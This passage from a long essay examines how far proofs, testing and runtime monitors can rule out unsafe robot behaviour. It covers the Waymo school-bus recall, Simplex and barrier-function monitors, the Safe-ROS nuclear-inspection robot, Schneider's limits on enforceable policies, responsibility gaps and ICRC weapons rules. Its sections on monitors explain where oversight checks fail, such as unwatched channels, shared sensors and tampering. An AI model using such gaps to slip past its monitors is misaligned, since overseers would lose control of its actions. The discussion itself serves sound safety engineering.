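Smith argued that no proof of correctness could have prevented this. To write a program, people first have to describe the world in simplified terms, as a set of objects with certain properties. He called this description a model. The specification and the program both use the model's terms. A proof shows that they agree with each other, but not that the model matches the world the machine acts in. If the model includes missiles and aircraft but not the moon, the program can meet its specification and still report the moon as an attack.

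Further proofs do not remove this gap, because even a more detailed specification leaves things out. The braking proof has the same limitation, since it applies only to a robot whose brakes work as the model assumes. The cart's model treats the speed sensor's reading as the cart's speed. If the sensor counts wheel turns and the cart slides down an icy ramp with its wheels locked, the reading is zero. If someone then presses the button, the lid opens while the cart is moving at 2 m/s, even though the program has worked correctly.

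Smith's argument still allows us to trust some models more than others. Engineers have tested models of braking on dry concrete many times and know roughly when the models fail, but nobody has a comparable model of everything that can happen in a busy kitchen.

### Severe uncertainty

Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, argues that robots often involve what she calls severe uncertainty, meaning that people do not know what will happen and cannot reliably assign probabilities to it. She attributes this to the robot's complexity, which is greater when training has set part of its program, and to its interaction with surroundings that its designers do not know in advance.

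Her example is a team of robots that searches a building for victims after a gas leak. The team can have long-range sensors and move slowly, or have short-range sensors and move fast. Each robot's specifications are known, but there is no method for predicting which version will do better in that building. Simulations help only to a degree, because it is often unclear why their results carry over to a real building.

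Schiaffonati recommends explorative experiments, in which engineers try out a robot to see whether it does its job and gradually refine their understanding of how it behaves in given circumstances. She thinks it is almost impossible to predict what will happen in a new setting without experimenting there.

That argument is persuasive for forecasts of how well a robot will perform, but less so for exclusions. Someone who knows a search robot's motors can rule out its moving at 50 m/s, whatever building it is in. When an exclusion depends on the surroundings, severe uncertainty about them limits testing as well as proof. Test results carry over only to similar conditions, and in this case nobody knows whether the robot will meet them.

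*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) lists reasons why designers can never anticipate everything. People invent new objects after a robot goes on sale. Developers ignore some rare events to save time and money. Owners use robots in places the developers have never seen, attackers look for whatever the developers overlooked, and ordinary events combine in too many ways for anyone to check. Marron and colleagues therefore want robots to have ways to ask a person for help and general rules for unfamiliar situations, such as slowing down when they cannot make sense of what is happening.

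### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Designers of self-driving cars in the United States can foresee that the cars will encounter school buses. When a bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. In Texas, for instance, drivers must then stop and stay stopped. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had designed its cars to do so, but in the autumn of 2025 some of them stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it.

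Waymo explained the cause in a report to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Its software included a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The feature had been in use for some time without causing this problem. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the road.

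The fault came from the combination of the feature and the new prediction method. An inspector who examined the feature before August would have had no reason to reject it on this ground, and one who examined only the new prediction method might not have thought of school buses.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on too soon. On the same day in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an unsupervised Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side. A news report of this incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October.

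Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July, but that was before the August release, so those miles were evidence about different software. Waymo later linked 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault. The cars were driving about two million miles a week, so that is roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Some passes must have gone unnoticed, so the fault probably occurred more often than that, but a tester could easily have driven the new release for 100,000 miles on ordinary roads without seeing anything wrong. A simulated bus stop would be a much quicker test, provided that it also made the software register the car as blocking the bus.

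The recall report does not describe the tests that Waymo ran before the August release. On 3 December, NHTSA asked for them in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which covered every relevant test and simulation, every related design change since March 2020, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The last number is needed to calculate how often the cars failed per encounter.

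Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo reports that the correction passed validation, and it installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November. The software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. It also changes how the cars behave around school buses in other ways. Waymo filed the recall in December for all 3,067 affected cars and stated that the fault had caused no collisions.

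The passes continued. In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). It said five of them happened after Waymo gave assurances about the software in a letter of 5 November. Some of the cars in those five cases may still have been waiting for the update, but a delayed update cannot explain a case two months later.

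At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

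The November correction addressed a car that put clearing the road ahead of waiting for the bus. In January the car moved off after a person gave it false information, so a proof that the corrected software always waits when it believes a bus is signalling would not have ruled this out. Marron and colleagues recommend letting robots ask people for help, but their replies then become inputs to the controller. An inspector could have found this failure by checking what the car would do after each possible answer, without predicting that anyone would give the wrong one.

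Waymo said in 2025 that it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than that the cars never pass a stopped bus. In 2026 the regulator opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. A citation depends on a camera or a witness recording the car, so cars may have passed stopped buses in that period without being cited.

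## Building robots so that a small part settles the question

To foresee Waymo's school-bus fault, an inspector would have had to understand how two parts of a large program worked together. Engineers can sometimes design a robot so that nobody has to read its complex controller. They send the controller's commands through a runtime monitor, which checks each one and overrides any that would break a rule. If every command has to pass through the monitor and an inspector can verify the monitor, the inspector can rule out the robot acting on a rule-breaking command. This holds whatever the controller does, even if it is a network with 7 billion parameters, contains a backdoor or simulates a Turing machine.

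### The Simplex arrangement

Simplex is a design of this kind that Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller, which does the job well but which nobody has verified, with a simple fallback controller that somebody has. A switching rule determines which of them drives the robot. On each cycle:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
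2. The monitor works out which states the robot could pass through before the next check if it carried out the command.
3. If the fallback could still keep the robot safe from every one of those states, the monitor passes the command to the motors.
4. If not, the monitor discards the command and the fallback takes over.

The states from which the fallback can still succeed are the recoverable states.

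The braking proof for wheeled robots fits this pattern. The fallback is to brake fully, the recoverable states are those with *d* > *v*²/(2*b*), and the switching rule is the longer condition the robot must meet before accelerating. Suppose the robot from that example is moving at 1 m/s with a wall 0.45 m ahead. Its complex controller commands acceleration, and the monitor allows it because the rule requires only about 0.41 m. A tenth of a second later, the robot is moving at 1.1 m/s and the wall is 0.345 m away. The controller commands acceleration again, but the rule now requires 0.475 m, so the monitor brakes. The robot needs just over 0.30 m to stop and comes to rest about 4 cm from the wall.

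In any Simplex design, the invariant is that the robot is in a recoverable state. Neither the fallback controller nor any command the monitor passes can move the robot into an unrecoverable state, so engineers can retrain or replace the complex controller without a new proof.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the complex controller's command entirely. A monitor based on a control barrier function changes the command only as much as it needs to. The designer chooses a quantity *h* that is zero or more in every permitted state and negative in every forbidden one. The monitor then allows only commands that satisfy

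d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive number. The left-hand side is the rate at which *h* changes. The closer *h* gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a permitted state therefore stays in one.

Suppose a cart drives straight towards a wall and has to stay at least 0.5 m away from it. If *d* is the distance to the wall, the designer can set *h* = *d* − 0.5. When the cart moves forward at speed *u*, *h* falls at the rate *u*, so the formula becomes

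*u* ≤ *γ*(*d* − 0.5)

With *γ* = 1 per second, the cart may drive at up to 2 m/s when the wall is 2.5 m away and at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. At 1 m, the monitor lowers a command of 1.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s and leaves a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the cart uses up at most a tenth of its remaining room between checks.

This version assumes that the cart can change speed instantly. At 3.5 m from the wall, the formula allows 3 m/s. A cart that can brake at only 1 m/s² needs 4.5 m to stop from that speed, so it would hit the wall. The designer can avoid this by including the braking distance in *h*, for example by setting *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), the margin in the braking proof. When this *h* reaches zero, the formula requires a moving cart to brake fully.

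The formula is short, but finding a suitable *h* can be difficult. In every permitted state, the motors must be able to carry out at least one command that satisfies the formula. Otherwise, the monitor has no safe command to send.

### A monitor for a nuclear inspection robot

*RAIN Principles for Safe Autonomous Systems White Paper* recommends using the strongest available verification wherever possible. A small monitor makes strong verification possible for robots whose main controllers are too complex to verify.

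*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a monitor built for a four-wheeled robot intended for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System, which lets a robot's programs exchange messages. ROS has more than 3,000 ready-made packages, but these often lack formal verification. The packages on this robot estimate its position from laser scans and plan its route, and an error in either can send it towards an obstacle.

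The monitor has three parts:

- A Java program reads the LiDAR, the robot's laser distance sensor, and reports "too close" if the smallest reading is below 5 cm.
- An agent with a single plan responds to "too close" by ordering a stop and recording that the robot has stopped.
- An interceptor sits between the navigation packages and the wheels. It forwards speed commands until the agent orders a stop, and then sends zero instead.

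Benjumea and colleagues chose to verify one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. They wrote a model of the interceptor in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool, and proved that every outgoing command is zero while a stop order is in force. They also model-checked the agent and found that whenever it believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped.

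That result is weaker than the requirement. The model checker cannot express time limits, so "immediately" became "eventually", which turned a safety property into a liveness property. An agent that took an hour to order the stop would pass. As soon as it sends the order, the agent also records a belief that the robot has stopped, even if the wheels are still turning.

For the check, Benjumea and colleagues replaced the LiDAR with a routine that supplies beliefs at random. The routine printed in their paper can supply "stopped" but never "too close". If nothing else supplied "too close", the property held trivially, because it only concerns what happens after that belief. This matters little for an agent with one plan, which anyone can check by eye, but it could hide a serious mistake in a larger agent.

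The 5 cm threshold is also the same at every speed. Even with no delay, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only if it is moving at less than about 0.45 m/s. A Simplex switching rule would trigger the stop earlier when the robot was moving faster.

Benjumea and colleagues tested the robot in a simulated nuclear waste store, where it had to visit three inspection points and return. The monitor intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation settings, and it still intervened several times afterward. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions and into the robot's path, and the robot stopped each time it detected one within the threshold. They do not say how many trials they ran, so we cannot estimate the monitor's failure rate from these tests.

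They acknowledge other limits. The monitor and the navigation packages share a computer and a LiDAR, although the finished design should separate them. Nobody has verified the operating system underneath. The proofs cover the monitor's decisions but not errors in perception, delayed messages or faulty motors. They also say a hardware cut-off could do everything the agent does now, but they chose software because they want later versions to do more, such as taking the robot back to a door.

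### Contracts between modules

A verified monitor can stop working when someone changes another part of the robot. Suppose a new LiDAR driver reports distances in millimetres instead of metres. An obstacle 4 cm away now gives a reading of 40, which is not below the monitor's threshold of 0.05, so the monitor doesn't trigger a stop. The monitor's code is unchanged, and every proof about it is still correct.

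Mismatches like this are a particular risk in ROS robots, because the people who assemble them usually did not write the modules. *ECM Contracts* (2026) proposes giving each module a contract stating its assumptions about its interfaces, under six headings. A checking program compares the contracts before anyone installs a module, connects it to others or upgrades it. If a contract specified the units for distance, this check could catch the new driver's mismatch.

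*ECM Contracts* presents this as a check on whether modules fit together, not as a way to verify behaviour. Two modules can fit together even if one computes the wrong answer. The contracts that Cardoso and colleagues wrote for a planetary rover go further by stating what each part must achieve, but someone then has to prove or test that it does. *ECM Contracts* validates its method only on ROS systems, and argues but does not demonstrate that it would work elsewhere.

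### Restricting what programmers can write

Engineers can also restrict the controller's program so that an inspector can check any program the rules allow. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen end their 2022 report by calling for methods of this kind, which make programs correct by construction. Their first theorem depends on robots that can simulate any Turing machine. A programming language can prevent such simulation by offering only a few stored values with small ranges, so that a model checker can visit every state of any program written in it.

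*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses a notation called RoboChart, in which designers draw a robot's software as states and the transitions between them. RoboChart builds on part of UML, a common set of software diagrams, but gives each diagram an exact mathematical meaning. It represents the robot's body only by the functions the body provides to the software. Designers write the properties they want in a restricted form of English. A program called RoboTool then translates the design for two model checkers, runs them and reports the results. The results apply to the diagram, not to the robot's code. Checking can still be slow, as it is for neural networks.

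*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) restricts programs' actions instead of their computations. Programs in its language can compute anything, but to act they must produce an "intent", a finite record of the proposed action, its target and its details. The system that runs the program compares each intent with a policy, records its decision, and then allows the action, denies it or refers it to an outside authority. Each rule in the policy must always reach an answer. Rice's theorem still applies to the programs, but nobody has to judge them, because the policy applies to the intents.

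McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, reports 454 machine-checked theorems about the model. He also compared the working system with its specification on more than 70,000 random inputs and found no disagreement. His examples are software agents, such as one that issues refunds to customers. A robot's motor commands could take the same form, but a robot halfway down a staircase may not be able to wait for approval the way a refund can.

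### The ethical governor

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also claim that their theorems rule out "ethical governors", citing one that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for armed military robots. Arkin's governor sits between the robot's controller and its weapons. When the controller outputs a command to fire, the governor checks a list of prohibitions, such as one on attacking targets near a cultural landmark, and a list of orders that require force. It lets the robot fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one order does. Other researchers have treated such designs as workable, and in 2015 Dennis and colleagues called the idea of adding a governor "well understood".

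The disagreement comes from two meanings of "ethical governor". In their 2021 report, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann use the term for a method of verifying that robots' interactions are always ethical. Such a method has to determine from a robot's program what the robot will do. Arkin's governor passes or blocks a command after the controller has chosen it.

Because of this difference, neither construction in their proofs works for robots with a monitor. In one, a robot simulates a Turing machine and starts shooting at everything if the machine halts. A monitor can block any command to fire when the image contains no blue, without predicting whether the machine will halt. All robots with this monitor therefore satisfy the property "never fires at an image without blue". That makes the property trivial among them, and the theorem applies only to non-trivial properties.

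The contrary robot gets a prediction of its own message and sends the opposite. It could run a copy of the monitor and find that "go right" would be blocked, but the real monitor would still block "go right" and allow "go left". The robot cannot make the monitor wrong, because the monitor only checks the message it receives and doesn't predict which one the robot will send.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

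Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what this kind of blocking can achieve. He considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- **A monitor sees one run.** It cannot enforce "the vacuum cleaner's movements never reveal whether anyone is at home", because that depends on how the robot would have moved in other circumstances.
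- **It cannot see the future.** If a run has broken the rule so far, nothing that happens later may be able to put it right, or the monitor would not know whether to halt it.
- **It has to act at some point.** Every violation must therefore show up after a finite number of steps.

A rule may still depend on the past. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and the monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. A household robot's monitor could enforce a similar rule that forbids the robot from transmitting anything after its camera has been on in a bedroom.

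Monitors cannot enforce every safety property, however. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can halt the program, but time keeps passing. For the same reason, it cannot enforce "the robot moves on within ten seconds of a shot" by freezing the robot, because that would guarantee a violation.

A moving robot's momentum causes the same problem, since halting the program does not halt the robot. If a monitor waited for the command that would make the robot hit a wall, it would act too late. It has to enforce a stricter rule, such as always leaving room to brake. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but may forbid harmless behaviour as well. In the extreme case, the stricter rule forbids all behaviour.

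His result also assumes that the monitor observes every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with it. Whoever writes the rule has to find every way of performing the forbidden action. For example, a monitor that blocks messages sent over Wi-Fi does not stop a robot from transmitting over Bluetooth.

### Why "act ethically" is harder to enforce

A governor needs a rule that it can check using the proposed command, the robot's present state and any stored data. It can check "Never fire within 50 metres of a hospital" if it has an accurate map and knows the positions of the robot and its target. "Act ethically" may be impossible to enforce this way, partly because a governor that only blocks commands cannot prevent wrongs of omission, such as a medical robot failing to answer a patient's call for help. Some ethical judgements also depend on facts that are hard to sense, such as whether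 a soldier walking forward with raised hands means to surrender. Arkin assumes in his design that the robot can identify its targets accurately.

An ethical governor cannot enforce a rule that nobody can state in a form it can check, however simple its code is. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann similarly argue in their 2021 report that ethical laws for robots must leave no room for meaningful differences of opinion. They give the rules of chess as an example of well-designed rules. A governor can easily enforce rules like those, but people disagree about many ethical questions that a robot might face.

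### Blind spots and false alarms

A monitor depends on its sensors as much as the controller does. Light from a LiDAR mostly passes through clear glass, so a monitor and controller that share a LiDAR may both miss a glass door. An ultrasonic sensor can detect the glass, which is one reason to give the monitor a different type of sensor. In Austin, a monitor that relied on the remote assistant's answer would also have let the Waymo car drive past the school bus.

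A more cautious monitor also raises more false alarms. If it checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in every 10,000 checks, it will stop the robot about every 17 minutes. People may then get used to overriding it, like the Therac-25 operator in Tyler.

Even an error-free monitor can stop a robot from doing much. In a busy corridor, for example, a monitor that enforced the braking rule for moving obstacles would make the robot move very slowly.

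### When stopping is not safe

Halting a program never breaks the kind of safety property that Schneider's monitors enforce, but stopping a robot can be dangerous. Benjumea and colleagues warn that their robot might stop next to a hazard. It would then be hard for the robot to get away, because their interceptor replaces every speed command, including one to reverse, with zero while the stop order is in force.

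For a walking robot, stopping takes skill. Think of the robot as a weight on top of a light leg. To come to rest, it has to put its foot ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of

*v*√(*z*/*g*)

where *v* is its forward speed, *z* is the height of its centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². At 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 m up, this distance is about 0.3 m. If its foot is not that far forward, it has to take another step or fall. A 60 kg robot of this height could release about 530 joules in a fall, more than a thousand times the energy of an arm moving at the limits for ISO's Class I.

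An emergency stop that cuts the power at once may therefore cause the accident it is meant to prevent. ISO has been preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively on legs or wheels. It was still a working draft in 2025.

A fallback that has to do more to reach safety is less likely to be a small part that an inspector can easily verify. A walking robot's fallback has to keep the motors powered, find somewhere to put the next foot and balance until the robot is standing still or sitting down. Whether it can do this from a given state depends on the floor ahead as well as the robot's speed. An inspector still doesn't need to read the main controller, but has to verify a fallback controller that can take at least one good step. Benjumea and colleagues want their robot to return to the door, and a fallback that drives it there needs to know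 where the robot is and which way is clear.

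## Predictability, responsibility and permission to use a robot

If a walking robot's fallback controller fails and the robot falls on someone, people will ask who is responsible, and they usually look for whoever had control of the machine. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody has enough control over a machine that learns, so it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the things it does.

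### Matthias's argument

The argument covers both moral and legal responsibility. It has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between suitable alternatives.
2. To control a machine, people have to be able to predict how it will behave.
3. A machine that goes on learning changes its own rules while it is in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do.
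4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does, and nobody else does either.

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual describes how the machine behaves in normal use, so the operator can predict its behavior and accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. If the machine does something outside that description, the manufacturer is responsible. His example is a candle, whose "manual" is common knowledge. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

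He then imagines lifts in an office tower that learn the building's traffic patterns. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted this wait. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child.

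Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for some ordinary accidents. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common, but he thinks giving these machines up is unrealistic.

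In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if nobody can be responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes, it is wrong to use that weapon in war.

### Blame for testing, warning and selling

Even if nobody could have predicted what a robot did, someone decided to sell it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without properly warning of their dangers in the manual. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

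Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021) base a theory of fault on that point in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*. American law often treats people as at fault if they failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Developers cannot make a complex robot fully predictable, but they control how thoroughly they test it and how clearly they explain its limits. Smart and colleagues therefore look for fault in missing or badly run tests, missing warnings, and misunderstandings between developers, sellers and users about what the sensors can recognise and what the software is supposed to do.

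In one of their cases, from 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to help her. The designers may never have considered people who sleep on floor mats. If so, they could be at fault for not testing for that, even though nobody could have predicted this particular accident.

Smart and colleagues want warnings to be specific. If developers have tested a car only on paved surfaces, they can warn users about grass or design the car to stay on pavement. A general disclaimer that the car may be unpredictable leaves users with the risk without helping them avoid it.

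Lawmakers can also impose strict liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm even if they weren't at fault. Smart and colleagues find the arguments for this compelling in some contexts. Under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. Strict liability deals with only part of Matthias's problem, because it doesn't settle who deserves blame.

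Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible can take several forms, such as demanding an explanation or imposing a penalty, and that these practices are flexible enough to cope with learning machines. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

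### Control without forecasts

Matthias's argument assumes that people cannot control what they cannot predict. But the lift manufacturer can control some things without predicting where each lift will be at a given time. It can fit an interlock so that the doors never open onto an empty shaft. It can also add a fixed rule that sends a lift to any call left unanswered for five minutes, overriding the learned program if necessary. Nobody will then wait more than half an hour, as long as a working lift can get there within 25 minutes.

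Matthias notes that the manufacturer might be able to prove that its algorithm will eventually minimise the total waiting time of all passengers. That proof would not rule out a very long wait for one of them, because it covers only the total. If the manufacturer could easily have added the five-minute rule and did not, it seems fair to hold the manufacturer responsible for the executive's wait.

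Similarly, the robot dog's manufacturer could not have known that the dog would learn to gallop, but weaker motors would have limited its speed in any gait, including ones it had not learned yet.

Another of Matthias's examples shows this kind of control. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it report cancer in uncertain cases, so it very rarely misses a case but raises more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms, provided everyone knows the system's limits beforehand. That may be right, but the programmer still chose which kind of mistake would be rare, despite being unable to predict any patient's diagnosis.

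Matthias also claims that nobody can look at the information stored in a neural network or find out what information is missing from it. This claim would be too strong if it meant that nobody could rule anything out, as Katz and colleagues' proofs about collision-avoidance networks show. It is closer to the truth for a model with billions of parameters, but even then a runtime monitor can rule out some behaviours without anyone looking inside the model.

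A manufacturer can therefore be answerable for a whole class of acts without being able to forecast any of them. Suppose a household robot hits a child with its arm:

- If the manufacturer had said that the arm could never move that fast, it has to answer for a mistaken proof or a false assumption.
- If it could have limited the arm's speed at reasonable cost but did not, it has to answer for that omission.
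- If nobody knew how to rule out such a blow without making the robot useless, it has to answer for its decision to sell the robot anyway, and for its tests and warnings.

That decision may have been reasonable, as it can be reasonable to sell kitchen knives. If so, the injury may be an ordinary accident for which nobody is to blame, like the loss of the Mars vehicle. Someone who agrees with Matthias could object that blaming a manufacturer for taking a risk differs from blaming it for the injury. But we often blame people for injuries they could not have predicted in detail. If a man leaves a loaded gun in a playground, we hold him responsible for the shooting that follows, although he could not have known which child would pick up the gun.

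The impossibility theorems do not excuse a manufacturer or an army, because nothing in them requires anyone to deploy a program they have been unable to judge. Englert and colleagues worry that a government might still blame a robot's war crime on the halting problem and call it "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception".

### Can a robot be a moral agent if its code rules things out?

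Another way to fill the gap would be to hold the robot itself responsible. One objection is that an inspector can read the robot's code and show that it will never do certain things, which makes the robot look more like a tool than an agent. Whether that objection works depends on what moral agency requires.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that agency depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer takes into account. At a given level, they count something as an agent if it meets three conditions:

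- It is interactive, so it and its surroundings affect each other.
- It is autonomous, so it can change its state without an outside trigger.
- It is adaptable, so its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

One example is MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that Donald Michie built in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads that stand for moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose the next move, then adds beads to the boxes used in a win and removes beads from those used in a loss. An opponent who sees only the moves over many games sees a player that learns, while someone who studies the boxes sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads and, at that level, no adaptation.

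An inspector who opens the boxes can also rule out moves. If a box has no bead for a corner square, and the operator adds only beads of the colour just played, MENACE will never play that corner from that position. On Floridi and Sanders's account, MENACE is still an agent at the opponent's level of abstraction even after the inspector learns this. They call an agent moral if its actions can cause moral good or evil, so a robot with readable code could be a moral agent.

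However, Floridi and Sanders say that an artificial moral agent can be accountable, as the source of some good or evil, without being responsible in the sense of deserving praise or blame. People can respond to a harmful one by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf replied in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) that designers remain responsible even for agents that learn. The designers know the level at which the program is visible, so they cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to how independent the robot looks to its users.

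Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents*, denies that computers are moral agents. She starts from the traditional view of action, in which an agent's mental states cause its behaviour and must include an intention to act. She argues that computers lack such intentions, but that they are still more than natural objects such as rocks, because their designers built them to behave in certain ways for certain purposes. She therefore thinks people should judge a computer system together with its designers and users.

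Johnson also considers systems whose behaviour is not fully determined, and doubts that this gives them anything like human freedom. So in her view, a robot would not become a moral agent just because its code was too complicated for anyone to rule anything out. The contrary robot supports her view, because its program is very simple, yet nobody can correctly announce its next turn.

Daniel Dennett argued that an agent can be responsible for an act even if the agent could not have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. In *I Could Not Have Done Otherwise – So What?* (1984), he recalls Martin Luther's supposed words, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Luther was not trying to avoid responsibility by saying this. Dennett adds that nobody could get him to torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars. We can rule out that act because of his character, and he is still just as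 much a moral agent.

Dennett also thought that one useful sense of "could have done otherwise" is compatible with determinism. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he discusses chess programs that run on a deterministic computer. Suppose a program loses because it did not castle. If someone reran the game under exactly the same conditions, it would lose again in the same way. But if it would have castled in slightly different circumstances, it makes sense to say that it could have castled, whereas a program with no instructions for castling could not have.

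An exclusion is a stronger claim than the one Dennett thought irrelevant. If an inspector shows that a robot never reverses in any situation, it could not have reversed even in Dennett's sense, and blaming it for not reversing would be pointless. But the same robot may turn left in some situations and right in others, so the exclusion does not affect whether it could have turned the other way. This does not make the robot responsible for its turns. Dennett's argument removes determinism as an objection to holding the robot responsible, but a moral agent also needs abilities such as understanding and weighing reasons, which a few lines of code for choosing a direction do not provide.

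### The Red Cross position on unpredictable weapons

Governments have to decide which robots to permit before philosophers agree, and the decision is most urgent for weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once someone has activated them, select and attack targets without human intervention. The definition covers landmines and some drones. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt a treaty expressly banning unpredictable autonomous weapons.

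The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines a weapon as "unpredictable", and so covered by the proposed ban, if its design or the way people use it does not allow them to understand, predict and explain how it functions and what effects it will have. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. In the ICRC's view, using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind. The ICRC gives weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples, and is particularly concerned about those that can change how they function after an attack has begun.

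In the ICRC's view, a commander using an autonomous weapon has to make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC does not expect the commander to forecast which enemy vehicle will trigger a strike, because users of these weapons do not choose the exact target, time or place. In effect, the commander has to rule out unlawful strikes, on assumptions that cover all reasonably foreseeable changes, such as a family driving into the area.

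That is only feasible if there are few possibilities to consider, so the ICRC also wants to restrict the autonomous weapons that remain legal. These weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, in places without civilians. The restrictions would also limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes. Some of these limits could be physical. In still air, for example, a drone that flies at 50 m/s and has fuel for 20 minutes cannot hit anything more than 60 km from its launch point, whatever its software does.

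The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. One reason is that the law has no single agreed way to surrender. Some states regard a white flag as surrender, while others see it only as an offer to negotiate. In sensor readings alone, a soldier putting down a rifle may also look much like one about to raise it. An inspector trying to prove that a weapon never fires at someone surrendering would not have an exact specification to check the weapon against.

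The proposal asks for reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects. An army could try to establish this certainty with tests, documents or a mathematical proof, as long as the user could understand and predict the weapon well enough.

### Reviewing new weapons under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, already requires states that have joined the treaty to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

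Article 36 requires a legal conclusion but does not prescribe a method. A state may rely on testing, documentation or proof, and does not have to publish the result. The ICRC argues that reviewers can review a weapon only if they can anticipate how it will operate in its normal or expected circumstances.

It also says that states must review a weapon again if learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. If this happened during an attack, the earlier review would be out of date before the next strike. As with other trained controllers, the simplest remedy is to freeze the software between reviews.

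### Englert and colleagues' recommendations

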